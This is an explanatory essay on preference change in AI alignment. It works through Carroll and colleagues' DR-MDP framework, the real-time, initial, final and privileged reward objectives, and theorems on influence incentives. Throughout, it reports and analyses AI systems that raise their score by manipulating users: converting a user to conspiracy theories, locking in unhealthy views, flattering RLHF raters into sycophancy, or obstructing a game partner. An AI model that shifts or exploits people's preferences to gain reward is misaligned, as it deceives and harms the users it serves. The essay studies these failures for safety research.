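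So no policy is best for both. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal with respect to every cognitive state the person could reach. Preferences can change without making the model ambiguous. If Bob came to love jazz twice as much, but the same playlists remained best for him, one policy would still be optimal before and after the change. The definition also doesn't depend on how serious a disagreement is. If one policy were optimal for ninety-nine of a person's hundred possible selves, and the hundredth would do very slightly better with another, the model would still be normatively ambiguous.

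Carroll and colleagues chose Bob's numbers as plausible ratings of each outcome in each state. The ambiguity doesn't depend on the size of the numbers. If we multiplied all of influenced Bob's numbers by a thousand, each Bob would still favour the same policy. Size matters only when a designer adds or compares the two Bobs' rewards, which assumes that their preferences can be measured on one scale.

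To choose a policy despite the ambiguity, the designer needs an objective U(ξ) that scores a whole trajectory ξ, the full record of outside states, cognitive states and actions. The optimal policy has the highest expected score. U might rely on Bob's evaluations at the start, at each moment or at the end, for example. In choosing U, the designer also decides, perhaps unintentionally, whether turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist counts as a success.

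### Can the preferences simply go into the state?

An engineer might reply that a standard MDP can already handle this, because its state can contain anything, including θ. A single reward function could then depend on Bob's cognitive state as well as on the action.

When the system first shows Bob a conspiracy theory, he moves from his natural state to his influenced state. Natural Bob gives this step −100 and influenced Bob gives it +100, but the engineer's reward function has to give it one number. The usual convention would be to use Bob's state at the start of the step, so that his current self evaluates each moment. An engineer who follows this convention adopts one of many possible objectives without arguing for it.

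Alternatively, the engineer could leave the number open until someone decides whose evaluation to use. The enlarged MDP is then in the same position as a DR-MDP without an objective. Carroll and colleagues argue that the DR-MDP is still better notation, because it can express how natural Bob evaluates a step that happens while he is influenced. Such evaluations can matter a lot, because many people would object to a future in which they are happily manipulated, even though they wouldn't object once they were in it.

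In the DR-MDP, $R_\theta$ depends on the outside state and the action, but not on the person's cognitive state when the action happens. Natural Bob therefore has to give the same −100 to a video that converts him and to one he sees after his conversion, though he might mind the first much more. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions that could evaluate changes from one cognitive state to another would represent meta-preferences more directly.

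### Turning a DR-MDP into an ordinary MDP

Once the designer has chosen an objective, an ordinary MDP can represent the problem. Carroll and colleagues prove that for any DR-MDP and any objective U(ξ), there is an MDP with the same optimal policies. In this MDP, each state contains the entire history so far, including past cognitive states. The reward is zero until the last step, when the system receives U(ξ) for the completed trajectory. Every trajectory has the same score in both models, so the same policies are optimal.

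If Bob's interaction lasts two steps, it has four possible histories. The table shows the final reward for each history under two objectives, one that uses only natural Bob's evaluations and one that uses only influenced Bob's.

| What the system does | Natural Bob's evaluations | Influenced Bob's evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, then nothing | 20 | −200 |
| Nothing, then conspiracy theories | −90 | 0 |
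| Conspiracy theories, then nothing | −90 | 0 |
| Conspiracy theories both times | −200 | 200 |

Each column gives an ordinary MDP with a fixed reward function, which a standard algorithm could solve. A system trained on the first column would leave Bob alone, while one trained on the second would convert him. The theorem applies equally to both and gives no reason to prefer either, because the designer has to supply U before the construction can begin.

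Keeping the whole history in the state can also take a lot of computation. With two actions per step, Bob's case has over a million possible histories after twenty steps. Some objectives require much less information in the state. For instance, if Bob's current self evaluates each moment, the state only has to include his current θ.

### The same numbers with a different verdict

Carroll and colleagues use a second example to argue that a designer can't find the right objective by studying the model, however closely. Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which makes her energised, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. When tired, she gives +10 to being left alone and −100 to a nudge. When energised, she gives −100 to being left alone and +100 to a nudge. Diana wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired, although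 she knows she won't want it then.

Diana's case has the same numbers and transitions as Bob's. Yet many people would say that the trainer should nudge Diana because her energised self is a better judge of what is good for her, and hardly anyone would say this of influenced Bob. A rule based only on the numbers and transitions has to treat the two cases alike. If it favours the self that the system brings about, it will influence Bob as well as nudge Diana, and if it favours the original self, it will do neither.

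A designer could write a single U(ξ) that gives the right behaviour in both cases, because an objective can refer to particular people and states and so favour natural Bob and energised Diana. Carroll and colleagues suggest that no single U(ξ) does this, which is too strong if read literally, but they accept that such made-to-measure objectives are easy to write for toy examples. They are more worried about systems that must handle many such cases. A social media feed may affect someone's hobbies, travel plans and political party, and nobody could list the right answer for each in advance.

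The argument also relies on a judgement about Diana that not everyone shares, because perhaps the trainer should respect her wish to be left alone. Carroll and colleagues raise this worry about paternalism, and they rate leaving Diana alone as roughly acceptable and nudging her as hard to assess. Someone who shares the worry can apply the same rule to Diana and Bob.

However, the argument needs only one pair of cases with the same numbers and opposite right answers, and there are clearer cases than Diana's. A hiker confused by hypothermia might want to be left in the snow but be glad of the rescue once he was warm. We can give him Bob's numbers too, and almost everyone would rescue him.

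But we would rescue him because he is confused, and the numbers don't represent his confusion. The same objection applies to Carroll and colleagues' examples. If the model recorded whether the conspiracy theories were false, or whether Diana had hired the trainer to get her off the couch, the cases would no longer look alike. Carroll and colleagues concede that their argument relies partly on an incomplete description, but reply that designers will in practice find it very hard to identify every relevant fact and to learn from people how much each one matters.

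The objection is right that a fuller model could distinguish the cases, but that doesn't determine what the system should do in each. Suppose the designer adds a variable recording whether the material shown to Bob is false. This changes the optimal policy only if U penalises changing people's minds with false material, and the designer has to decide whether it should. So reward numbers and transitions still cannot determine whose evaluations count, and further facts help only when combined with a view about why they matter.

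### Learning cognitive states and how they change

The examples assume that the designer already knows the person's possible cognitive states, the reward function for each and the transitions between them. In practice, the designer would have to learn all of these from data.

Carroll and colleagues sketch a way to estimate Bob's reward functions and how his cognitive state changes without following him through his conversion. It assumes that different people can share a cognitive state, and that these states change in the same way for everyone. The designer gathers a large and varied group of people, sorts them by cognitive state and learns a separate reward function for each subgroup. The function learned from conspiracy theorists is used for influenced Bob, and the one learned from people who reject the theories is used for natural Bob. The designer then estimates the transition function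 from records of how people's cognitive states changed as they used the system.

Both assumptions are strong, since two people who believe the same conspiracy theory may want different things from their feeds. The procedure also requires the designer to observe people's cognitive states directly.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier method, which infers preferences that the designer cannot observe. It represents preferences and items as lists of numbers. If Alice's preferences for news and sport are 2 and 1, a clip that is half news and half sport is worth 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 1.5 to her. A neural network estimates her current preferences from the menus she has seen and the choices she has made. The method then predicts her next choice from this estimate, using an assumed rule for how people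 choose. Training adjusts the network to make these predictions fit users' actual choices.

The designer can then forecast how a new recommender would affect Alice's preferences before deploying it. The new recommender offers a menu, the trained model simulates her choice, and both become part of her history for the next round. In experiments with simulated users, this method predicted changes in preferences almost as well as one that was given the true dynamics. Real users would be harder to predict, because nobody knows exactly how they choose, and a new recommender may produce histories unlike any in the training data.

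Past choices are also compatible with many different reward functions. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey the methods that economists and machine-learning researchers use to infer preferences from behaviour. Suppose r is a person's true reward function, β is the discount factor and p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. For any function h that gives a number to each state, the reward function

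$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} h(s')\,p(s' \mid s,a) - h(s)$$

leads to exactly the same behaviour as r.

For example, suppose Alice takes the bus to a café, and let h be 5 at the café and 0 everywhere else. If we ignore discounting, $r_h$ adds 5 for taking the bus and subtracts 5 when she leaves the café, so the two cancel out. But if the route changes so that the bus no longer goes to the café, $r_h$ still adds 5 for taking it and never subtracts anything. Under r, she has no reason to take the bus any more, but under $r_h$ she may well keep taking it. We could not have learned which function was right from any record of her earlier trips.

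Like the new bus route, a new recommender can change what follows from a user's choices. Two reward functions that fit her past equally well may then lead to different predictions. Rawat and Rust report that observing the same person in two sufficiently different environments can identify her rewards up to a constant. This assumes that her rewards are the same in both environments, so the comparison fails if the second environment also changes what she wants.

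Behaviour can also change while preferences stay the same. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), a film viewer tries several genres before finding that she likes thrillers most. Her reward function is the same throughout, and she is only discovering what it is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues first assume only that she is a "no-regret" learner, meaning that her average loss from not always choosing the best option shrinks towards zero. An observer can then identify her favourite genre fairly well by assuming that it is whatever she chose last. But they prove that no method can be sure of recovering her full reward function, since a viewer who settles on thrillers may never reveal whether she prefers westerns to comedies. Recovery becomes possible under the stronger assumption that she keeps choosing every genre, with probabilities that increasingly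 reflect how much she likes each one.

If the reward function can change at every step, even more explanations fit the same behaviour. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) narrows them down by looking for the one with the fewest changes of reward function. This is a reasonable default for someone who changes career once, but it would be less suitable for preferences that drift slowly. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) instead infers switches between a set of distinct goals. In an earlier model, each switch depended only on the current goal, but here it can depend on everything that has happened so far, so the model can represent fatigue or satiation, which build up gradually.

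### Is there one true reward function?

If a single true reward function underlay all of Bob's cognitive states, the designer could learn that function and ignore the rest. The reduction theorem shows that a single function can always be written down if it can depend on Bob's whole history. But to be the true one, it would have to contain the correct U(ξ), and Carroll and colleagues doubt that a correct U(ξ) exists.

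Asking Bob wouldn't settle whose evaluations should count, because he would have to answer in either his natural or his influenced cognitive state, and in each he would presumably favour the evaluations he makes in that state. We also can't put him in the ideal, fully informed state discussed earlier. Carroll and colleagues note that Roderick Firth, a philosopher who proposed judging actions from such a standpoint, even required the ideal observer to be omniscient.

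Carroll and colleagues also consider the possibility that each cognitive state has its own true reward function, with no single function that unites them. Even perfect reward learning would then produce a different reward function for each state, as in a DR-MDP. If a single true function exists but the available methods can't recover it, their errors will vary with the person's moods and beliefs, so the estimates will still conflict. Better methods would reduce the conflict only if a single true function exists. In either case, the designer needs a rule for handling any remaining conflict.

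### Later models

A model can allow preferences to change without representing the system's influence on them. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) describes a game with many rounds. In each round, the human has a preference θ that the assistant cannot see. The human acts, the assistant responds, and both receive a reward that depends on the two actions and on θ. The preference can change between rounds, but the game has no rule by which the assistant's action affects the next θ. The game can therefore represent an assistant trying to keep up with Alice's changing tastes, but not one that influences them. It also scores each round by the preference she has in that round.

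Kanwal and Tran go in the other direction and divide up what a DR-MDP combines in θ. Their model has a world state x, a preference state θ made up of several layers (from immediate wants to abstract values), and a separate belief state b. It also distinguishes the system's action a from the interaction structure m, which is how the product presents information and options. In a video app, a would be the clip that the algorithm recommends, and m would include whether autoplay is on. All five affect the next world state, preferences and beliefs, which the model marks here with a prime and draws together from one probability distribution:

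$$P(x', \theta', b' \mid x, \theta, b, a, m)$$

With this model, a designer can say that a message about salt changed what Alice believes about a burger without changing her values. The designer can also ask whether a change in her preferences came from the algorithm or from a decision by the app's designers. But θ and b are hidden, so the system has to infer them from what Alice says and does, and the same behaviour may fit several combinations of preferences and beliefs.

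Kanwal and Tran differ from Carroll and colleagues on the true reward function. They assume a true measure of the person's well-being over the whole trajectory, which includes both satisfied preferences and more objective aspects of a good life. The system can't observe this measure, so it maximises an estimate, subject to limits on how it may change the person. Kanwal and Tran conclude that a model with changing preferences cannot determine what a system should do without further assumptions about which changes are improvements. Their own model also needs such assumptions, and they leave open how to divide θ into layers and how to measure the distance between two sets of preferences.

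## What happens if the user's current, initial or final preferences decide?

Once a designer has written down a DR-MDP, what remains is to choose the objective, the rule for scoring a whole course of interaction. The simplest rules pick one of the person's selves to evaluate each step and add up the results:

$$U(\xi) = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{j}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here $j$ is the cognitive state whose reward function evaluates step $t$. Four of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare differ only in $j$. The table applies these four to Bob over ten steps, assuming he starts in his natural state.

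| Objective | Evaluating state $j$ | Never show conspiracy theories | Always show them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | $\theta_t$, his state at that step | 100 | 800 |
| Initial reward | $\theta_0$, his state at the start | 100 | −1,000 |
| Final reward | $\theta_H$, his state at the end | 100 | 1,000 |
| Privileged reward, natural Bob | $\theta^*$, one state that the designer picks | 100 | −1,000 |
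| Privileged reward, influenced Bob | $\theta^*$, one state that the designer picks | −1,000 | 1,000 |

Bob's reward functions are the same in every row, so whether the system should turn him into a conspiracy theorist depends entirely on whether his current, initial or final preferences are used to evaluate the steps.

### Real-time reward

Real-time reward is appealing because the person at each moment is the one who lives through it. It also adjusts to changes in taste. If Alice stops liking jazz, her assistant no longer gets any reward for playing it.

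If the system always shows Bob conspiracy theories, natural Bob evaluates the first step at −100 and influenced Bob evaluates each of the remaining H − 1 steps at +100. The total is −100 + 100(H − 1), compared with 10H for doing nothing. Doing nothing has the higher total over two steps (20 versus 0), but showing the theories has the higher total over three (100 versus 30), and the difference grows by 90 with each further step.

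Natural Bob objects to all of these videos, but real-time reward counts only his objection to the first, because by the second step he has come to want them.

A defender of real-time reward could accept this result. If the numbers are right, Bob is 110 worse off in the first step than he would have been and 90 better off in each of the other nine, so he is 700 better off overall. On this view, we are uncomfortable with the result only because we don't believe the numbers.

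Carroll and colleagues reply that the sum is meaningful only under two assumptions. The first is that a person's good over time is the total of separate amounts for separate moments, which some philosophers deny. The second is intertemporal comparability, meaning that influenced Bob's 100 and natural Bob's −100 are on the same scale. Even if both assumptions hold, reward learning must be accurate enough to support the comparison. If a reward model is fitted separately to each Bob's feedback, there is no obvious way to check that the two scales match.

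The defender might also say that if becoming a conspiracy theorist were really so bad for Bob, natural Bob would have rated it much lower. But to prevent his conversion over ten steps, he would have to rate the first video below −800, and over a hundred steps, below −8,900. So his rating of one video would have to depend on how long he expects to use the system.

Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting, in which people misreport their preferences to get the result they want. If natural Bob may do this, influenced Bob may too. Suppose natural Bob lowers his rating to −1,000, so that ten steps of conspiracy theories total −100 and doing nothing becomes the best policy. Influenced Bob can then raise his rating from 100 to 130, which brings the total to 170 and makes conversion the best policy again. Neither has a reason to stop, and the designer can no longer tell from the ratings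 how much either Bob minds.

This reply rebuts the idea that natural Bob should adjust his rating to the horizon. It is weaker against the suggestion that he honestly thinks the first video is far worse than the rest because it is the one that changes him. As noted earlier, a DR-MDP can't represent that opinion.

### When both selves agree

Real-time reward can also go against a preference that all of a person's selves share. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a person has two possible selves. The system can either intervene, which makes the person the second self at the next step, or do nothing, which makes them the first.

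| | Do nothing | Intervene |
|---|---|---|
| First self | 5 | 0 |
| Second self | 25 | 20 |

Each self prefers inaction by 5 points. The model isn't normatively ambiguous, because never intervening is the best policy for both. Yet the best policy under real-time reward is to intervene at every step except the last. Over ten steps, the scores are:

| | Never intervene | Intervene nine times, then stop |
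|---|---|---|
| First self evaluates every step | 50 | 5 |
| Second self evaluates every step | 250 | 205 |
| Real-time reward | 50 | 185 |

The system gains by keeping the person in the state that gives higher numbers to everything, including the things that state likes less.

Whether this is a mistake depends on what the numbers measure. If they measure how good each moment feels, the person feels better in the second state, and a friend might reasonably want to bring it about. If they measure what the person wants the system to do, both selves want the same thing. Carroll and colleagues favour respecting that shared preference, because they think any comparison between the selves is for the person to make.

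In practice, systems usually measure preferences from clicks and ratings, which reflect how users evaluate what the system did. People rate more generously in some moods. If Alice gives five stars to everything after a glass of wine, a system scored by her ratings at each moment can raise its score by suggesting wine, even if she always prefers the evenings when it doesn't.

### Final reward

People often understand an experience better once it is over, because they have seen the consequences and their preferences have usually become more refined. The rescued hiker, once warm, can judge the rescue better than he could in the snow. Final reward therefore uses the person's preferences at the end to evaluate every step.

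*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) gives some support to waiting for later judgements. It discusses people whose answers change when they are repeatedly asked who should receive a kidney. If their later answers reflect well-formed preferences, an AI system should follow those. If their preferences are still forming, the developers should present more cases and align the system with the preferences they eventually form. But this applies only to changes that the paper calls "legitimate", and the paper suggests we may want to ignore the others.

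Final reward scores every step by the preferences the user has at the end, so it can favour influencing Bob even when the interaction lasts a single step (H = 1). If the system does nothing, he is still natural Bob at the end, and he gives the step 10. If it shows him a conspiracy theory, he is influenced Bob at the end, and he gives the step 100. Converting him is therefore the best policy, because the calculation leaves out the −100 that natural Bob would give that step. Under real-time reward, the best policy at H = 1 would be to leave him alone.

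Under final reward, the system's actions determine which self does the evaluating, so the system can raise its score by changing the user and achieving little else. In the example with two selves, the best policy over ten steps is to do nothing nine times and intervene at the last step. The second self then scores the whole period at 9 × 25 + 20 = 245, whereas the first self would have scored ten steps of inaction at 50.

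Final reward also relies on comparing one self's scores with another's. If influenced Bob gave conspiracy theories 5 instead of 100, the system would leave him alone, because natural Bob gives inaction 10. The objective favours whichever possible final self would score its own outcome highest.

### Initial reward and lock-in

Initial reward avoids this problem by fixing the evaluator before the system acts, so changing Bob can't change who evaluates the steps. When natural Bob is the evaluator, the system leaves him alone. Alice's assistant would keep refusing to order the burger, as she first asked.

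But the system may meet Bob after he has become a conspiracy theorist, in which case his initial preferences are those of influenced Bob. If a friend talks him out of his beliefs halfway through, the system still scores +100 for each theory it shows him, so the highest-scoring policy is to persuade him of them again. Carroll and colleagues call it reward lock-in when a system unnaturally keeps a person with one reward function. They adapt the term from discussions of whether advanced AI could lock in the values of a whole society.

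A therapy chatbot could do similar damage. In Carroll and colleagues' example, developers learn a reward function from the current preferences of a user called Charlie, who then endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. They train the chatbot to score well on this function over long simulated conversations. The chatbot may encourage those patterns, even if Charlie would have come to question them without it.

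Developers could retrain the reward model every few months, which works if the person has been free to change in the meantime. But if the system has kept Bob a conspiracy theorist, he will tell the developers he wants more conspiracy theories, and the new reward model will match the old one. Kanwal and Tran count both such lock-in and manipulation as alignment failures, and they intend their limits on how a system may change a person to prevent both.

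### The poet who hates poetry

Lock-in keeps a person's first preferences in place, but serving those preferences can also cause the person to lose them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*. In their version, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would come to dislike being one.

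Under initial reward, the ambitious Derek evaluates every step, so the best policy is to push him into poetry and keep him there. The Derek who writes the poems gives each step −10, or −1,000 over a hundred steps, yet the assistant counts that life as a success. Carroll and colleagues point out that lowering the later Derek's rating by any amount would not change the assistant's policy, because initial reward does not use that rating.

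The assistant's goal is to get Derek to write, and his coming to hate poetry is a side effect of the writing. A system can therefore change a user's preferences even when the change brings it no benefit.

In another example, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than his target, so the assistant can get him to drink two only by making him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. By his original preferences, drinking two units rates 0, up from −1 for drinking one. But once he is anxious, he rates drinking two at −5, because he is worried and still missing his target. Carroll and colleagues admit that the example is implausible, though many people have used a fitness app that worked this way.

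Real-time reward does better in both cases. The assistant leaves Derek alone, because his misery as a poet would lower the reward, and it doesn't frighten the man who wants to drink more water. Final reward produces an odder policy for Derek, in which the assistant pushes him to be a poet at every step except the last, when it lets him stop. He is then ambitious again when he looks back, and he rates the years of poetry highly because he no longer has to live them.

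The system could also start from the person's initial reward function but replan at every step, using their current reward function to evaluate all the steps ahead. It would still push the ambitious Derek into poetry, but it would stop once he disliked it. Bob would gain less, because as long as he is a conspiracy theorist, the system has a reason to keep him one.

### Privileged reward

With privileged reward, the designer picks one self and uses its preferences to evaluate everything, regardless of when the person holds those preferences or whether they ever do. This is reasonable when one self is plainly the better judge. Hardly anyone would object to letting the clear-headed hiker decide about the rescue. Carroll and colleagues see nothing wrong with the objective if the chosen self's evaluations lead to good behaviour.

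Several methods make such a choice implicitly. The model of the video app privileged Alice's deliberate side by using that side's preferences to measure her welfare. Carroll and colleagues also put attempts to correct for people's biases in this group, including the program that allowed for temptation when it inferred a preference for the vegetarian café. Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal of "coherent extrapolated volition" goes further and would rely on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, so the evaluator would be someone the user will never be.

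Using the initial reward also privileges one reward, selected by when the system happens to meet the user. If it meets Bob a month before his conversion, natural Bob evaluates everything, and if it meets him a month after, influenced Bob does. A deliberate choice would at least have a reason behind it, but the designer has to supply that reason. In Derek's case, the ambitious self would have the assistant push him into poetry and the unhappy self would have it leave him alone, though neither is confused or misinformed.

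Choosing which self evaluates a policy doesn't keep the person in that self's state, either. If the designer privileges ambitious Derek, the best policy turns him into unhappy Derek. Under privileged and initial reward, all the numbers in the sum come from the same self, so a designer who doubts that different selves' numbers are comparable can still use either reward. But both ignore how every other self evaluates the outcome.

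### One kitchen, four robots

The video game Overcooked lets us compare these objectives in a single setting. A human player and a robot cook soup together. Each dish needs three onions in a pot and then a plate for serving, and earns the team 25 points. Carroll and colleagues imagine a version in which the player also cares which job he does. They reason through what the robot would do but don't train one.

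A number θ between 0 and 1 represents how much the player likes delivering onions rather than plates:

$$R_\theta = \Delta_{\text{score}} + \theta \cdot [\text{he delivers an onion}] + (1-\theta)\cdot[\text{he delivers a plate}]$$

Each bracket is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. The player comes to like whatever he does. Each onion he delivers moves θ halfway towards 1, and each plate halves it. If θ starts at 0, three onions in a row raise it to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875.

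Suppose the user starts at θ = 0, caring only about plates. A dish is then worth at most 26 to him. If he cared only about onions, it would be worth up to 28, because a dish takes three onions and only one plate. Under either real-time or final reward, the robot can therefore gain by standing in front of the plates until he gives up and starts carrying onions.

Optimising for initial reward reverses the robot's behaviour. If the player wanders into a corner of the kitchen where there are onions, he could easily drop one into a pot on his way back, which would help the score. But this would raise his θ to 0.5, and he might then want to work on onions and deliver fewer plates. His initial preferences give no reward for delivering onions, so the robot has a reason to block his way.

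With privileged reward, the designer would have to decide how much a person ought to enjoy carrying onions. If the designer sets θ\* to 1, the robot steers every player towards onions, and if they set it to 0, it steers every player towards plates.

These incentives are small compared with the score. A change of taste can add at most 2 points per dish, so if blocking the plates loses the team one dish worth 26 points, it takes at least 13 more dishes to make up the loss. The robot would obstruct the player only when doing so lost few points or the game was long. But the player doesn't particularly want to become a different sort of cook, and all four objectives may give the robot a reason to interfere with what he comes to enjoy.

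### Which objective does each training method resemble?

Developers rarely choose among these objectives explicitly. Carroll and colleagues argue that the way developers collect feedback still determines which self evaluates the steps, at least if the data about each user reveal their cognitive state, people in the same state change in the same ways, and training covers the kinds of people the system will later serve. The table lists the objective that most closely matches each method.

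| Training method | Closest objective | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Recommender trained by reinforcement learning on clicks or viewing time | Real-time reward | A click may not be an evaluation |
| RLHF on single replies, with each word as a step | Final reward | The rater is often not the user |
| RLHF on single replies, with each reply as a step | The current self's reward for one step only | The rater is often not the user |
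| A rating of every reply, with training on the total | Real-time reward | Not known to be common in 2024 |
| One rating for a whole conversation | Final reward | Conversations differ in length |
| Reward model learned once, then optimised over long conversations | Initial reward | The user must not change while the model is learning |
| Correction of feedback for biases | Privileged reward | The designer decides what counts as a bias |

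Recommender systems are one of the closest matches to real-time reward, because users give feedback on their own experience as it happens. According to *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, designers typically build these systems to maximise engagement. As with the video app, the "current self" whose reward such a system collects may be only Alice's impulsive side. Many deployed recommenders also aim only at the next click or session, so their horizon differs from that of full real-time reward.

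RLHF on single replies appears twice in the table because the answer depends on what counts as a step. If each word is a step, the rater evaluates the reply only after reading all of it, when it may already have changed their mind. A reply can then score well by flattering the rater, sounding authoritative or leaving out inconvenient information. Carroll and colleagues suggest this may help explain why chatbots trained this way are sycophantic. Treating each word as a step requires every rater to return to the same state of mind before reading the next reply, and it stretches preference change to include changes in a rater's opinion of a reply.

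If each reply is a single step, nothing later in the conversation counts. Both descriptions fit the same training run, so it makes little sense to ask which objective the developers "really" used. Under either description, a reply is rewarded for pleasing whoever is about to rate it.

The person giving feedback is often a paid rater reading somebody else's conversation. Training then rewards the chatbot for influencing the rater, and it affects users only because what wins over a rater is likely to win over a user too. This is a gap in the mapping, because a rater who sees Bob's conversation from outside may well mark the chatbot down for encouraging his conspiracy theories, even though Bob would have marked it up.

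The three assumptions are also unrealistic. If the data don't reveal people's cognitive states, the reward model mixes feedback from many people in many different states. Carroll and colleagues describe the result as a privileged reward based on an arbitrary blend of selves that may never match any user. They think such a blend is unlikely to strike the right balance between a person's preferences by accident, so the table probably makes current methods look better than they are.

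Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, report that training on human preferences still relies mostly on comparisons between replies within a single session, and counts whatever the user endorses at the end of the turn as success. Product incentives such as retention targets add to the pressure for immediate satisfaction. Anderson and colleagues take OpenAI's withdrawal of overly flattering updates as a sign that the problem isn't rare. The table omits training on tasks with checkable solutions, because no user evaluates the answers.

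Anderson and colleagues want providers to offer an optional mode trained and tested for long-term well-being, using delayed measures such as whether the user regrets a decision or has made progress towards a goal. In terms of the four objectives, this gives more weight to the user's later self, weeks or months after the conversation. It should reduce sycophancy, because a user who has had time to see through flattery will no longer reward it.

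Measuring regret has the same basic weakness as final reward, since a system can reduce regret by changing what the user regrets. Six months after his conversion, Bob would report no regret. Some of the other outcomes that Anderson and colleagues mention are harder to satisfy in this way, such as whether the user's beliefs have become more accurate. By that measure, Bob's conversion would count as a failure however pleased he was with it.

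## When does a system gain by changing what the user wants?

Each of the four objectives can reward a system for turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist or for keeping him one. To say when this happens in general, we need a definition of influence. People's preferences change anyway, so the definition has to compare what happens with the system to what would have happened without it.

### Influence and the inaction baseline

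Carroll and colleagues use an inaction policy, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, which does nothing at every step. They call the way a person's reward function would develop under this policy the natural reward evolution. Let $\xi^\theta = (\theta_0, \theta_1, \ldots)$ be the sequence of cognitive states that the person passes through. Chance may play a part, so the natural evolution is a probability distribution over such sequences. A policy π influences the person if it leads to a different distribution:

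$$P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) \neq P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy influences the person. If at least one optimal policy lets the person's preferences evolve naturally, there is no incentive, because the system can get the highest score without influencing the person.

On this definition, influence can be good or bad. A maths tutor that never influenced its pupils would be useless. Keeping someone the same can also be influence. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist and would lose interest in the theories if left alone, a system that keeps him interested is influencing him. If instead Bob's friends convert him while the system does nothing, the system has not influenced him.

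It can be hard to say what counts as inaction. A personal trainer can stay silent, but a news feed has to show something. In one example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction, because a feed ranked by upvotes would probably show it by default. They admit this choice is somewhat arbitrary. If the baseline were life without the app, showing ordinary news might count as influence too.

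### Incentives without intentions

A system can have an influence incentive without having any aim concerning the user's preferences. Carroll and colleagues give the example of an objective that rewards only randomness. A music service trained on it would play songs at random, and some listeners would come to like genres they would never have chosen. Their tastes don't affect the service's score, but the best policy still changes those tastes, so the service has an influence incentive.

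A system with an incentive to influence users may not learn to do so. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. The recommender can improve its predictions or drive away the users who are hard to predict. The incentive to drive users away is "present" if doing so would raise the score. A present incentive is "revealed" to a learning algorithm if the algorithm would tend to learn this behaviour given enough capacity and training, and "hidden" if not. The system may still not "pursue" a revealed incentive, because training was too short or because it was too hard to learn which recommendations drive people away.

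An influence incentive means that the highest-scoring policy changes what the user wants. A particular system may not have learned that policy, and whether it has depends partly on the time horizon used in its training.

### Three effects of the horizon

Researchers have disagreed about whether long or short horizons are safer. Carroll and colleagues explain the disagreement by separating three effects of a longer horizon, and one of their constructed examples shows all three. In it, a system scored by real-time reward either does nothing throughout, which earns 1 point per step, or tries to influence the person throughout. The influence takes two steps to work, and the system loses 10 points on each. After that, the changed person gives the system 9 points, then 8, then 7, and so on.

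| Horizon (steps) | Total for doing nothing | Total for influencing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −10 (too short to change the person) |
| 2 | 2 | −20 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 15 | 15 | 19 |
| 16 | 16 | 15 |

First, a longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. A system trained on one-step interactions can't learn a plan that takes two steps. Second, a longer horizon gives influence time to make up for the reward it initially loses, which happens here at six steps. Bob's conversion similarly starts to increase total reward at three steps. Third, a longer horizon includes more of the long-run harms in the system's total reward, as long as those harms eventually lower the reward. From 16 steps onwards, the system gets more reward by leaving the person alone.

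The horizon at which each effect appears depends on the kind of influence. Carroll and colleagues imagine a developer who lengthens a recommender's horizon to get rid of clickbait, which lets the recommender learn to make users addicted. They also construct a case in which influence is optimal at odd horizons but not at even ones. Influence earns 1 point at every step, while inaction earns almost nothing at the first step and then alternates between 2 and 0. Such a case is unlikely in practice, but it shows that no general rule links the horizon to influence.

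### Why long horizons often favour influence

Carroll and colleagues prove that, for one class of models, real-time reward creates an influence incentive whenever the horizon is long enough. In these models, which they call 2-reward DR-MDPs, the person has only two cognitive states, $\theta_{\text{old}}$ and $\theta_{\text{new}}$, and starts in $\theta_{\text{old}}$. All transitions are deterministic. The person changes to $\theta_{\text{new}}$ only if the system takes a particular action in a particular state, which the system can reach, and the change is permanent.

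Let $\bar r(\pi, s, \theta)$ be the average real-time reward per step that a policy π earns in the very long run, starting from outside state s and cognitive state θ. Let $s_0$ be the starting state, $s'$ the state just after the influencing action, and $\Pi_{\text{old}}$ the set of policies that never take that action. Suppose that for some policy π and some positive number ε,

$$\bar r(\pi, s', \theta_{\text{new}}) - \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_{\text{old}}} \bar r(\pi', s_0, \theta_{\text{old}}) > \epsilon$$

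The condition is that the system can earn more reward per step from the changed person than it could ever earn, on average, from the unchanged one. By the theorem, every optimal policy influences the person when this condition holds and the horizon is long enough.

The proof constructs a policy that goes to the right state, takes the influencing action and then follows π. Because there are finitely many states and nothing happens by chance, this policy ends up repeating a cycle, and the steps before the change don't affect its long-run average. That average is more than ε higher than the average of any policy that never influences the person. Over enough steps, this advantage outweighs any loss at the start, so beyond some horizon no policy without influence can be optimal. For example, if a system loses 200 points by influencing someone and then gains an extra 0.5 per step, it recovers the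 loss after 400 steps.

So if the interaction lasts long enough, the system gains by changing what the user wants, even if the advantage is tiny and arises only because the new self rates everything more highly.

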